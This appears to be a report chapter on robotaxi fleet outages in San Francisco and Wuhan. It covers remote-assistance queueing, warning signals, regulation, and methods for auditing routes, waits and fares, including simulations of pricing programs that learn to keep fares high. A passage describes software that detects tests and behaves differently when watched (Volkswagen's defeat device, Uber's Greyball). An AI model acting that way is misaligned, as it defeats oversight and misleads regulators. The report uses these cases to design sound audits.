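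Only Waymo knew how many cars had stopped, and when. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company was still withholding this information on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave some figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point. Confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. The fleet had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving itself away, and people had to collect the other cars.

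SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) soon misreported the main figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. The filing counts stops, so a car that stopped three times is counted three times. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or another stationary vehicle ahead, so the total does not measure its effect on traffic. That caution is fair, but the filing does not give the number of different cars that stopped or how long they stayed stopped, and an examiner would need both to estimate the effect.

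At a city hearing in March 2026, officials presented evidence from their own records. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and had once spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

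In The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency management director says the trouble began "almost immediately" after the lights went out, but Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours. A car blocked a crew responding to the substation fire, which supports her account unless that crew was a late reinforcement. Timestamps from the dispatch centre and that car could settle the disagreement.

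### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Around 9 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stopped robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu. More than 100 had stopped, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. According to a screen in one car, it had malfunctioned and staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Other cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, where some passengers were afraid to open the door.

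Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure* reports that, according to the police, passengers could leave safely and nobody was hurt. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. Both accounts may be accurate, because an unlocked door can still open onto fast traffic.

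The operator's staff gave outsiders little help. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a customer service representative who knew of no widespread malfunction and could look into a problem only with a vehicle number. Staff who look up one car at a time may not notice that 100 have stopped. According to EVMagz, a small trade site, customer service staff blamed "network abnormalities".

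The shared cause remains uncertain. The police called it a system malfunction and did not elaborate. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that a fault in cloud communication or software had triggered a "safe stop" in every car. Miller (2026) blames the cloud system in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, an article on an investor site, and adds that China stopped issuing new permits on 29 April. Either claim would need to be confirmed with the Chinese authorities before anyone relied on it.

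The Next Web (2026) calls the event a correlated failure, in which every vehicle fails in the same way, at the same time and for the same reason. The matching symptoms suggest one cause, but a lost connection, an expired certificate or a bad software update could each produce them. An investigator would need the server logs and the list of recent changes to tell which one occurred, and only the operator has those records.

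### The Presidio, 4 July 2026

Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks and then tried to go home at the same time. The Golden Gate Bridge was closed. In the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, people filmed rows of Waymos stopped in the road. Because everyone was in a traffic jam, drivers took a while to recognise that some of the cars ahead would not move even when the road was clear.

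The shared cause was partly outside the fleet. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, unplanned road closures. Some cars then ran out of battery in the jam. Clearing them took hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, but the public accounts do not show whether the cars did too.

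SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a report that a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo at a junction instead of driving around it. Human drivers gradually realized the line was not moving and overtook it one car at a time. Waymo's filing on the blackout includes "yielding behind another stationary vehicle" among the routine causes, but here the stationary vehicle belonged to the same fleet, and one breakdown can block a street if each car waits for the one ahead.

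Only Waymo knows how many cars were affected, how much charge they had, and whether they could reach an assistant. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports about a dozen cars, and ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens. The lower count is probably wrong, because KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* reports more than 30 cars in the event's only parking area. The mayor wrote to the state that the cars were already struggling with the crowds before the fireworks and later trapped public shuttles. A city supervisor sent Waymo a letter of inquiry, but neither letter is a finding on the cause.

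### How a queue for help stops a fleet

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how the backlog in the blackout could arise. Suppose 800 vehicles are driving through dark junctions, and each requests help once every four minutes while moving, then stands still until it has an answer. Seventy assistants take 30 seconds per answer, so they can clear 140 requests a minute.

If all 800 vehicles kept moving, they would send 200 requests a minute, 60 more than the assistants can answer. A queue therefore forms. But a vehicle that is waiting sends no new requests, so the flow of requests falls as the queue grows, until it matches what the assistants can clear. If W vehicles are standing still, this happens when

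(800 − W) × 0.25 = 140

which gives W = 240. At any moment, 70 of these vehicles are getting an answer and 170 are waiting for one. If all the lights failed at once, more than 220 vehicles would be standing still within ten minutes.

The average stop lasts 1 minute 43 seconds (240/140 minutes), the time the assistants would need to clear 240 requests. With half the staff, W rises to 520 and the average stop to 7 minutes 26 seconds. Slower answers have the same effect as fewer staff, so 70 assistants who need a minute for each unfamiliar scene clear requests no faster than 35 who need 30 seconds.

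| Case | Vehicles moving | Vehicles standing | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 vehicles, 70 assistants | 560 | 240 | 1 min 43 s |
| Half the assistants | 280 | 520 | 7 min 26 s |
| Twice the vehicles | 560 | 1,040 | 7 min 26 s |
| 89 assistants | 711 | 89 | 30 s |
| Half as many requests per vehicle | 753 | 47 | 30 s |
| 170 vehicles parked out of traffic | 560 | 70 | 30 s |

Once all the assistants are busy, they can keep only 560 vehicles moving, however large the fleet is. Doubling the fleet from 800 to 1,600 therefore only adds 800 stopped vehicles. For the same reason, the operator can park 170 of the original 800 without reducing the number in motion. Suspending service early is therefore much less disruptive than it seems.

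The number of standing vehicles rises sharply once every assistant is busy, which happens at about 0.19 requests a minute per moving vehicle. At 0.15 requests a minute, only 56 vehicles are standing, and an assistant is already answering each one. At 0.25, the request rate is only two-thirds higher, but 240 vehicles are standing, more than four times as many.

The calculation leaves out several things. Requests come in bunches, so a real team needs spare staff. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* reports Waymo's claim that its cars resolve most requests before a human responds, which would shorten the queue considerably. Waymo's roughly 70 agents also served the whole fleet, not only San Francisco. A stopped car can also block others that have sent no request, and if an assistant answers the fifth car in a line first, that car still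 cannot move. Smith suspects that the industry sorts and assigns requests poorly, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

The average stop also shows a weakness in the Commission's count, which includes only stops of at least two minutes. If every stop lasted the average 1 minute 43 seconds, the Commission would count none, even if 240 vehicles had stopped in the road at once.

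### Signals to watch

An observer can derive warning signals from these events and the calculation. The alarm levels in the table are illustrative, except for the 30-second hotline limit, which a California law has imposed since 1 July 2026.

| Signal | Example alarm | Can a city measure it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous stops | Ten vehicles of one fleet stop in traffic within ten minutes | Partly, from cameras, bus drivers and calls |
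| Clustering | Three fleet vehicles stand within 100 metres while other traffic passes them | Yes, where it has cameras |
| Request rate against staff capacity | Requests reach 80% of what the staff on duty can answer | No |
| Response time to vehicles | Average wait above one minute | No |
| Response time on the emergency hotline | No human answers within 30 seconds | Yes, from its own call records |
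| Blocked emergency vehicles | Any case | Yes, from dispatch records and crews |
| Passengers unable to leave | Anyone still aboard two minutes after asking to get out | Only if they call for help or someone finds them |

The request rate is the most useful of these signals because it is a leading indicator, rising before the cars stop. Waymo told the Commission that it now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. A regulator should ask at what level the alert goes off, when it would have gone off on 20 December, and who can then suspend the service. An alert limited to dark signals might not have gone off on 4 July, when closures and crowds were the problem.

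A city without this data can still detect a stoppage quickly if it combines its own records. In San Francisco, the dispatchers' 31 hotline calls, reports of blocked crews and residents' complaints were handled separately. One person with access to all of them, and a list of junctions with stopped robotaxis, might have identified a fleet-wide problem well before the company announced anything.

Ordinary congestion also makes cars stop simultaneously and cluster, so the city needs to compare the fleet with other traffic. Suppose 20 Waymos and 200 other cars are stopped on a street for ten minutes. The fleet is not at fault if all of them are waiting for the same closed road, but it probably is if the other cars start moving and the Waymos don't.

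The pattern of stops can also suggest their cause. Cars that halt within the same minute in unrelated places point to a shared server or program. Stops confined to streets with dark signals point to the signals and whatever the cars need to get past them. A line that grows backwards from one car suggests the others are waiting behind it. A city can record these patterns but needs the operator's logs to confirm the explanation, since a lost connection could look like a server fault from the street.

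Passengers are the hardest to observe from outside. Without data from the operator, a city would count only those who called 911. Waymo advises riders to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened when a car cannot proceed, although they may decide to leave. Its support staff contact riders if the car detects an interruption, so the operator could report how many people were aboard the stopped cars, how long each stayed there, and how many asked to get out.

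### Competing remedies

The most obvious remedy is to add remote staff. In the calculation, 19 extra assistants cut the number of standing vehicles from 240 to 89. But the company would have to pay them on ordinary days or be able to call them in within minutes. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives said it could increase assistance with demand, but they would not say how many people it had added. Extra staff also cannot help if the connection fails. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies automated driving, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at the same time.

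Waymo has put more emphasis on reducing the cars' reliance on assistants. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and make fewer requests. In the calculation, halving the requests leaves only 47 vehicles stopped and requires no extra staff. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so removing them could allow some mistakes that a person would have caught. It is unclear how many, because people make mistakes too, as a remote agent did when it gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Waymo should be able to compare near misses at dark signals before and after the change.

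Cars also need a good way to stop when no help comes. Smith wants the industry's definition of "minimal risk condition", the stable state a vehicle enters when it cannot continue, to set a minimum standard. He says a system that pauses in an active lane while it waits, in a way a human driver would not, arguably deserves a lower automation level than robotaxi companies claim. Pulling over before the battery runs out, or before passing the last safe exit from a ring road, would put the same idea into practice.

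Staged software release limits a different kind of failure, one caused by a fault in a new version. If an operator first installs the version on 40 of its 800 cars and waits a week, a fault that stops every car running it stops 40 cars instead of 800. Staged release would not have helped in the blackout, because the old version already contained the weakness and only a large outage revealed it. It also does not protect against the failure of a server that all versions use. For that, the operator would need separate servers for different groups of cars. Waymo's remedy for the blackout was a set of fleet-wide updates, so a reviewer should ask how gradually Waymo introduced them.

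Outage drills can reveal weaknesses that ordinary driving does not. An operator could simulate 800 dark junctions with half its assistants absent, then cut the connection to some of the cars. The drill should measure the signals in the table and include the city's dispatchers, since the hotline failed along with the cars. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended emergency plans and scenario exercises in late 2024. San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo to help develop shared emergency protocols, but at the hearing the company could not commit to connecting its software to the city's warnings about areas to avoid.

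These remedies address different faults, so an operator needs several. Extra assistants cannot help a car that has lost its connection, and a car that can pass a dark traffic signal without confirmation may still wait indefinitely behind a broken-down car.

### Calls for regulation

After the blackout, Koopman said that regulators would be derelict if they did not require proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called for federal regulation of remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Both told Reuters, in an article carried by Cyprus Mail, that operators should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The calculation supports their point about fleet size, because a team that copes easily with 300 vehicles can leave hundreds stopped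 when the fleet grows to 800.

Waymo replied in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission's rulemaking. It cited the alert, the blackout marking, incident managers on duty around the clock, and more than 100 specialists on call. After 4 July, it pointed to events it had supported successfully, such as World Cup matches. Those events are relevant, but a fleet can handle many planned events and still fail when closures are unplanned. A federal regulator rejected a similar defence in a July letter quoted by Entrepreneur, objecting to the treatment of emergency scenes as rare "edge cases".

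California has not yet required the proof that Koopman wants. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during operational disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, mitigations and messages to riders. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion, citing the blackout and the risk that robotaxis would block its trolley tracks. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion on 14 August. Staff considered the objection outside the scope of the review and left safe operation on public roads to the DMV. The approval shows that Waymo's passenger safety plan met the Commission's requirements, but it is little evidence of how the fleet would perform in another blackout.

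Federal action may not address how many requests a remote assistance team must be able to handle in an emergency. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced planned legislation on where assistants work, their qualifications, connection delay, and reporting, but the listed topics do not include emergency capacity. NHTSA is considering guidance chapters on remote assistance and emergency responders, but the guidance would be voluntary, and the agency is accepting comments until July 2027.

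The UN working group received more specific proposals in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The European Commission proposed amendments that would add an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, leading safety indicators, and a documented path from each finding to a correction. Britain's paper on remote support proposes settling the definitions first, without adding requirements. It then suggests possible rules for how a vehicle must behave when it does not receive the remote support it expects, as happened in the blackout. Another British paper notes that the rules do not yet provide for recording remote termination, so an order that disabled a whole fleet might leave no entry in the cars' required recorders.

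All of these are proposals for the next phase of the UN work, which the group is planning for 2026 to 2028. An outsider could check a recovery plan only if it gave figures for the request rate at which the operator suspends service, the time allowed for every car to leave the traffic lane, the number of crews available to collect cars that cannot move, and the longest a passenger may wait for help. A regulator could then compare those figures with the logs of a drill.

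## Auditing routes, waiting times and fares

A robotaxi can arrive safely, without blocking anyone, and still take a route that suits its operator better than its passenger. A longer route may end nearer the next customer or avoid a toll the operator would have to pay. Crash reports and deadlock monitors would not reveal this, and a passenger who makes the trip once has nothing to compare it with. An examiner can look for such detours by making many trips and comparing each with a second trip on a route the operator did not choose.

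Similar comparisons can reveal other ways a fleet might favour its operator. Each pattern in the table also has an innocent explanation, which the examiner has to rule out.

| Suspected pattern | Comparison | Innocent explanation | Evidence that helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer routes than needed | A second car that leaves at the same moment and follows a route fixed in advance | The fleet may not use some roads | A dated list of the roads open to the fleet |
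| Slower pickup in some districts | Requests from two districts at the same moment | Nearby cars are charging, or the kerb rules forbid stopping at the door | Positions and charge of idle cars; a map of permitted stops |
| Fares that rise together | The same trip priced in two companies' apps in the same minute | Both companies' costs rose, or a concert has just ended | A cost that changed for only one company |
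| Traffic pushed onto residential streets | Traffic counts on similar streets outside the service area | A main road is closed | Dates of closures; separate counts of fleet cars |

Test passengers can make the first three comparisons, but the last requires people or cameras on the street. Suppose traffic on a residential street rises from 400 to 520 cars a day after a fleet arrives, while traffic on similar streets elsewhere rises from 400 to 440. The street then has 80 more cars a day than the comparison would predict. If 70 of the cars now using the street each day belong to the fleet, the fleet accounts for most of the increase. If only ten do, the fleet may have diverted human drivers onto the street, or the cause may be unrelated to the fleet.

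How suspicious a detour is depends on the fare rules. An operator that charges by the minute earns more from a slow route. One that quotes a fixed fare beforehand loses money on every extra minute, so it would need some other reason for a detour, such as moving the car towards a charging station. A coordinated fleet may also lengthen one trip to shorten others, as at the system optimum in the two-road example, but then the operator should be able to show whose trips became shorter.

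### Matched test trips

Suppose a city wants to know whether a fleet's rides take longer than necessary. The examiner could proceed as follows.

1. List ordinary trips, such as from homes to stations and shops, and draw their dates and times by lot.
2. Draw by lot which test account will request each ride, so that no account always travels at rush hour.
3. Just before each ride, save the fastest route according to a navigation program the operator does not control. Save a second route that uses only roads open to the fleet.
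4. When the robotaxi sets off, send a second car along the saved route that answers the question being asked.
5. Record both cars' paths and travel times, and calculate the difference as a percentage of the second car's time.

Both cars drive through the same rain and rush hour, so most of the effect of road conditions cancels out. The examiner needs a rule, written before the audit, for whether a pair still counts if a crash closes a road after the routes are saved. Without one, the examiner could easily discard pairs that don't fit the desired result.

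A human driver may also go faster than a robotaxi on the same road. Comparing distances as well as times helps, because cautious driving doesn't make a route longer. On some trips, a human could drive a third car along the robotaxi's route. If the third car takes as long as the second, the robotaxi's driving is slow but its route is fine.

The examiner must choose the comparison route before the trip, because some other route nearly always turns out to have been faster. Suppose five routes take equally long on average, but each varies independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 10%. The fastest of the five on a given day will take about 12% less time than average. An examiner who chose the fastest route afterwards for comparison would accuse an honest fleet of a large detour.

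### How many trips an audit needs

Even without any detours, chance will make some robotaxi trips slower than their partners. The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest average detour worth detecting, δ, and the standard deviation of the paired differences, σ:

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / δ)²

For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96; if there were no real difference, one audit in 20 would still report one. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, so the audit detects a real detour of size δ four times out of five. For a 3% detour and a standard deviation of 10%, the formula gives (2.80 × 10/3)², or 87.1, so the examiner needs 88 pairs.

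Obi (2026), a company with a fare-comparison app, reports a median Waymo fare of $17.25 in the San Francisco Bay Area, so 88 robotaxi rides would cost about $1,500, which is affordable. Pairing the trips keeps the number low. If the examiner instead compared two separate groups of trips whose times varied by 30%, each group would need about 1,570 trips.

Smaller detours take many more pairs to detect, about 785 for a 1% detour. A 3% detour requires about 350 pairs if the standard deviation is 20% instead of 10%. Some of the chance variation also affects all trips on the same day. If the examiner makes ten pairs a day and the correlation between differences on the same day is 0.1, the examiner needs 168 pairs instead of 88.

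Testing many districts separately makes a false alarm more likely. With ten districts and no real detours, the chance that at least one fails at the 5% level is 40%. A simple correction is to test each district at the 0.5% level, which requires about 148 pairs per district.

A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out detours. If the average difference over 88 pairs is 1%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1% to 3.1%, which includes a 3% detour. The examiner should publish the interval along with the verdict.

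### Comparing waits between districts

The operator decides where idle robotaxis park, so it can make passengers in one district wait longer without refusing anyone a ride. *HCRide* (2025), a proposal for matching passengers with drivers, defines fairness in a way that an examiner could test. Under this definition, passengers in the same district and hour should wait equally long. Waits in different districts are compared with a benchmark for each district, since they should be shorter where there are more drivers per passenger.

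The second part suits human drivers, who choose where to work. Applying it to robotaxis could excuse the conduct being examined. If an operator keeps few cars in a poor district, the benchmark there rises and the long waits seem normal. The examiner should therefore first report the waits without this adjustment, then ask the operator to justify where it placed its cars.

A map can show patterns that a city-wide average hides. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) maps delays in coordinated fleets by where trips begin in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco. Its colours are standardised within each map, so they show which parts of a city have the longest delays but not which city has longer delays than the others. An auditor's map should also give the delays in minutes. In the Chicago test, a method designed to distribute delays fairly exceeded the two-hour limit for a run, so an operator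 may be right to object that a particular remedy is too slow for live dispatch.

### Audits of ride-hailing and robotaxis

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit that uses matched trips to examine robotaxi routes or waiting times by district. The nearest thing to a route test is one journalist's ride to the airport in San Antonio, described in KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026). The Waymo trip took 31 minutes, about twice the usual time in light traffic, and the car took residential streets instead of the highway. Waymo told the station that its cars do not use freeways in San Antonio.

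The trip was slower than a human driver's because of the freeway rule. Checking whether the car took the best route among the streets open to it requires the second saved route in the procedure above. Either way, the passenger had a slower trip for about $24, the same fare as Uber's.

Fare comparisons are more advanced. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Obi collected nearly 90,000 price and arrival-time offers in San Francisco over one month and compared requests for the same routes at the same times. The average fare was $14.44 for Lyft, $15.58 for Uber and $20.43 for Waymo. In a second round, from 27 November 2025 to 1 January 2026, Obi found median fares of $7.39 for Tesla, whose cars still had a human safety driver, $12.99 for Lyft, $14.94 for Uber and $17.25 for Waymo.

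These large samples consist of offers, which do not show which route the car would take or when it would arrive. The first set of figures are averages and the second are medians, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Obi also says that Waymo's premium over its two rivals had shrunk to 12–27%, whereas its medians imply 15% and 33%, perhaps because its reported percentages come from averages. The second period included the holidays and the blackout of 20 December, when Waymo suspended its service. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) points out that a low price can also come with a long wait.

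*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that riders saw fares without a breakdown by distance or time, and that their waits repeatedly differed from the app's estimates. First rides sometimes cost only a few yuan, while later ones cost nearly twice as much as conventional ride-hailing. An audit that compared a new account with an old one could therefore mistake an introductory discount for discrimination. Test accounts should have similar histories, and the examiner should record both the estimated wait and the actual one.

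Researchers have audited ride-hailing with human drivers more rigorously. In *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2021) sent passengers on nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft rides on controlled routes in Boston. For each ride, they randomly chose an account with either an African American-sounding or a white-sounding name. Uber drivers cancelled more often on passengers with African American-sounding names, but Ge and colleagues found no measurable increase in waiting times. An audit of waiting times alone would have missed the difference in treatment. As the researchers expected, names had no effect on cancellations on Lyft, because its drivers saw the name before accepting a ride.

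An auditor of robotaxis therefore has to find out at what point the software makes its choices. Robotaxis have no driver to read the passenger's name, but the dispatch program may use the pickup address or account history, which could lead to a longer wait, a higher fare or no available car.

Examiners can also collect records from people who already use a service. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 UK drivers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell, Uber's share of fares rose, and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. Drivers who join such a project may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself rule out other causes. Robotaxi passengers could similarly pool their receipts and trip histories. This would reveal differences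 between districts without test rides, though the trips would not be matched.

### Why tests should be unannounced

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software could detect the test. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the software identified these conditions from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It then switched the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

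Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The researchers did not need to read the software, because their road test lacked the signs the software used to recognize a test.

A robotaxi operator has many more signs it can use to recognize an auditor. It knows the account, phone, payment card and pickup address, and it can change its software overnight. In 2017, The New York Times reported that the ride-hailing company Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials investigating its service and show them nonexistent cars in its app. One of the signs it used was a payment card linked to a police credit union.

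To keep test trips from being recognized, the examiner should use ordinary phones and personal cards, spread the trips over several weeks, and avoid starting from government offices. Accounts that ride the same loop ten times a day are also easy to notice. Too many simultaneous requests could raise the fares the examiner is trying to measure.

An announced test is still useful for comparison with an anonymous one. The examiner can register some accounts openly with the operator, keep others anonymous, and request matched rides from both. If the official accounts consistently get shorter routes, that is evidence that the operator treats them differently, and the formula above gives the number of pairs needed to establish the difference. A regulator should secure the legal power to run anonymous accounts beforehand, since an operator's terms of service may forbid them.

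### Pricing programs that learn high prices

A company sets all the fares in its own fleet, so those fares will move together. Coordination becomes a competition problem when rival companies' fares stay high because their pricing programs have stopped competing, which can happen even if nobody instructs the programs to stop.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed this in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller's program chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the level a monopoly would charge. It remembers only the two prices of the previous period. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each of its 15 options, which makes a table of 3,375 numbers. After every period, it corrects one of them:

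new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. This δ is unrelated to the one in the sample-size formula. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, an old estimate of 5.00, a profit of 0.30 and a best next estimate of 5.20 give a new estimate of about 5.04. At first the program picks prices at random to gather data. Over time, it more often picks the price with the highest estimate. This method is called Q-learning.

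The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly. Two sellers reached 85% on average, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. Many cities would have only two or three robotaxi companies, so the results for two and three sellers are the relevant ones.

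High prices could also result from poor learning, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether a program would lose profit by undercutting the other. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price as well, and both gradually returned to the old level. The first program's later losses outweighed its immediate gain. When the programs had no memory, or gave little weight to future profits, profits stayed close to the competitive level. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

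### Doubts about realism

With one typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour settled. That is about 19 months at one price change a minute, or 97 years at one an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) raises this slow learning as an objection, but shows that a more advanced kind of program can learn to collude much faster in some runs.

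Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that companies could train their programs in simulation beforehand. They tested advance training by pairing programs that had each learned with a different partner. The profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance may save time, but the programs don't start out coordinated. When another seller entered and left at random, the measure also fell, to below 60%.

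*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and challenged the conclusion about punishment. Prices again settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and a forced price cut again led the other program to cut its price. But in 960 pairs, the other program also cut its price after a forced price increase, which gave it nothing to deter. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point, so their return after a price cut is little evidence of why they returned.

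The researchers then froze each program and calculated the most profitable way to play against it. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best longer plan raised profit by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stay high because the programs have stopped experimenting and never find the better plan. When the researchers paired frozen programs with new partners, prices fell 80% of the way back to the competitive level.

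This undermines the claim that the programs deter each other, but passengers would pay high fares under either explanation. The distinction matters more for remedies, because a regulator that made companies retrain or replace their pricing programs could disrupt the coordination, though the new programs might learn it again. Both experiments use a simple program in a stylised market. A robotaxi fare depends on place, time, distance and demand, which gives a program far more situations to learn than 225. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that giving the programs 200 prices to choose from, with the same amount of training, lowered prices to less than a quarter of the way to the monopoly level.

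*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that high prices can also come from much simpler programs, which estimate demand and then choose the best price for it without reacting to rivals. Suppose two companies both raise fares by 10% and each loses 5% of its passengers, but either would have lost 20% if it had raised fares alone. A program that doesn't account for its rival will estimate that passengers hardly care about price, and raise the fare again.

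### Separating coordination from common costs

Suppose two robotaxi companies both raise a typical fare from $15 to $18 in the same week. They may have coordinated, insurance may have become more expensive for both, or one may have raised its fare and the other followed in its own interest. The price curves could look the same in all three cases. Converging prices can also be a sign of competition. Obi attributes the smaller gap between Waymo and its rivals partly to lower Waymo fares and partly to higher Uber and Lyft fares, while Tesla charged less than half as much per kilometre as any of them.

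A cost that changes for only one company is more informative. If company A's charging contract adds $1 to the cost of each trip, A will probably raise its fares. Company B may then raise its own by a few cents because A has become less attractive to riders. If B immediately adds a full dollar although its costs have not changed, a shared cost cannot be the reason, and the examiner has grounds to ask for B's pricing records.

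Another test uses differences in when companies adopt pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with two competitors. Margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. Wholesale fuel costs are a poor explanation for this pattern because they affect stations with and without the software. A regulator could compare robotaxi fares across cities in the same way. If fares rise by $3 where both companies have adopted new software and by $1 in similar cities where only one has, the extra $2 needs an explanation.

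The most direct tests require copies of the pricing programs, which a regulator would normally have to demand. Examiners can run the copies together in a simulated market with fixed costs and demand, so a common cost increase cannot explain a rise in prices. They can then replace one program with a rival that always charges the competitive fare, pair each program with one it has not interacted with before, and force prices up as well as down. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stress that market data alone cannot identify the mechanism, because such data only show how one group of programs behaves together.

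An audit of price levels can miss high fares if the examiner doesn't know the operator's true costs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulation in which this happened with sellers' prices. Suppose a competitive fare is 20% above cost. If a trip costs the operator $10, the fare should be $12, but an operator that claims a cost of $15 can charge $18 and still appear competitive. The examiner should therefore check the main costs against invoices before judging the margin.

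Even strong evidence of coordination may not establish an offence, because competition law generally requires an agreement. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that the law's focus on overt communication does not account for how learning programs exchange information through the market itself, but that banning all such exchange would be a mistake. A city that grants operating permits may find it simpler to require operators to submit fares, costs and software changes in a form that allows these comparisons, which it can do without first proving an agreement.

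## Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

A regulator deciding on a fleet's permit may have a proof about four vehicles, a year of logs and the results of a route audit, and still not know whether this evidence is sufficient. A safety case connects the evidence to a claim through an argument. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this fleet does not obstruct emergency vehicles". The argument explains why the evidence (test results, logs, proofs and audits) supports the claim. Reviewers should spend most of their time on the argument, because an operator can supply plenty of sound evidence for a slightly different claim.

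### A short safety case and its weakest step

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA told developers of driverless vehicles in a letter that it had found a clear pattern of interference with first responders. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the agency described vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The letter set no performance standard, so an operator that wants to argue its fleet is good enough must propose its own threshold.

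Suppose the claim is that fewer than one encounter in 5,000 delays an emergency vehicle by more than a minute. The figures are invented.

| Step in the argument | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| In 99% of encounters, the car gets out of the way by itself | Track tests with sirens and lights; recordings of 3,000 encounters in ordinary traffic, 30 of which needed human help |
| In 99% of the remaining encounters, a remote agent or a responder moves the car within a minute | Records of 10,000 requests for remote assistance |
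| A long delay requires both to fail, so it happens in 1% of 1%, or one encounter in 10,000 | Multiplication |

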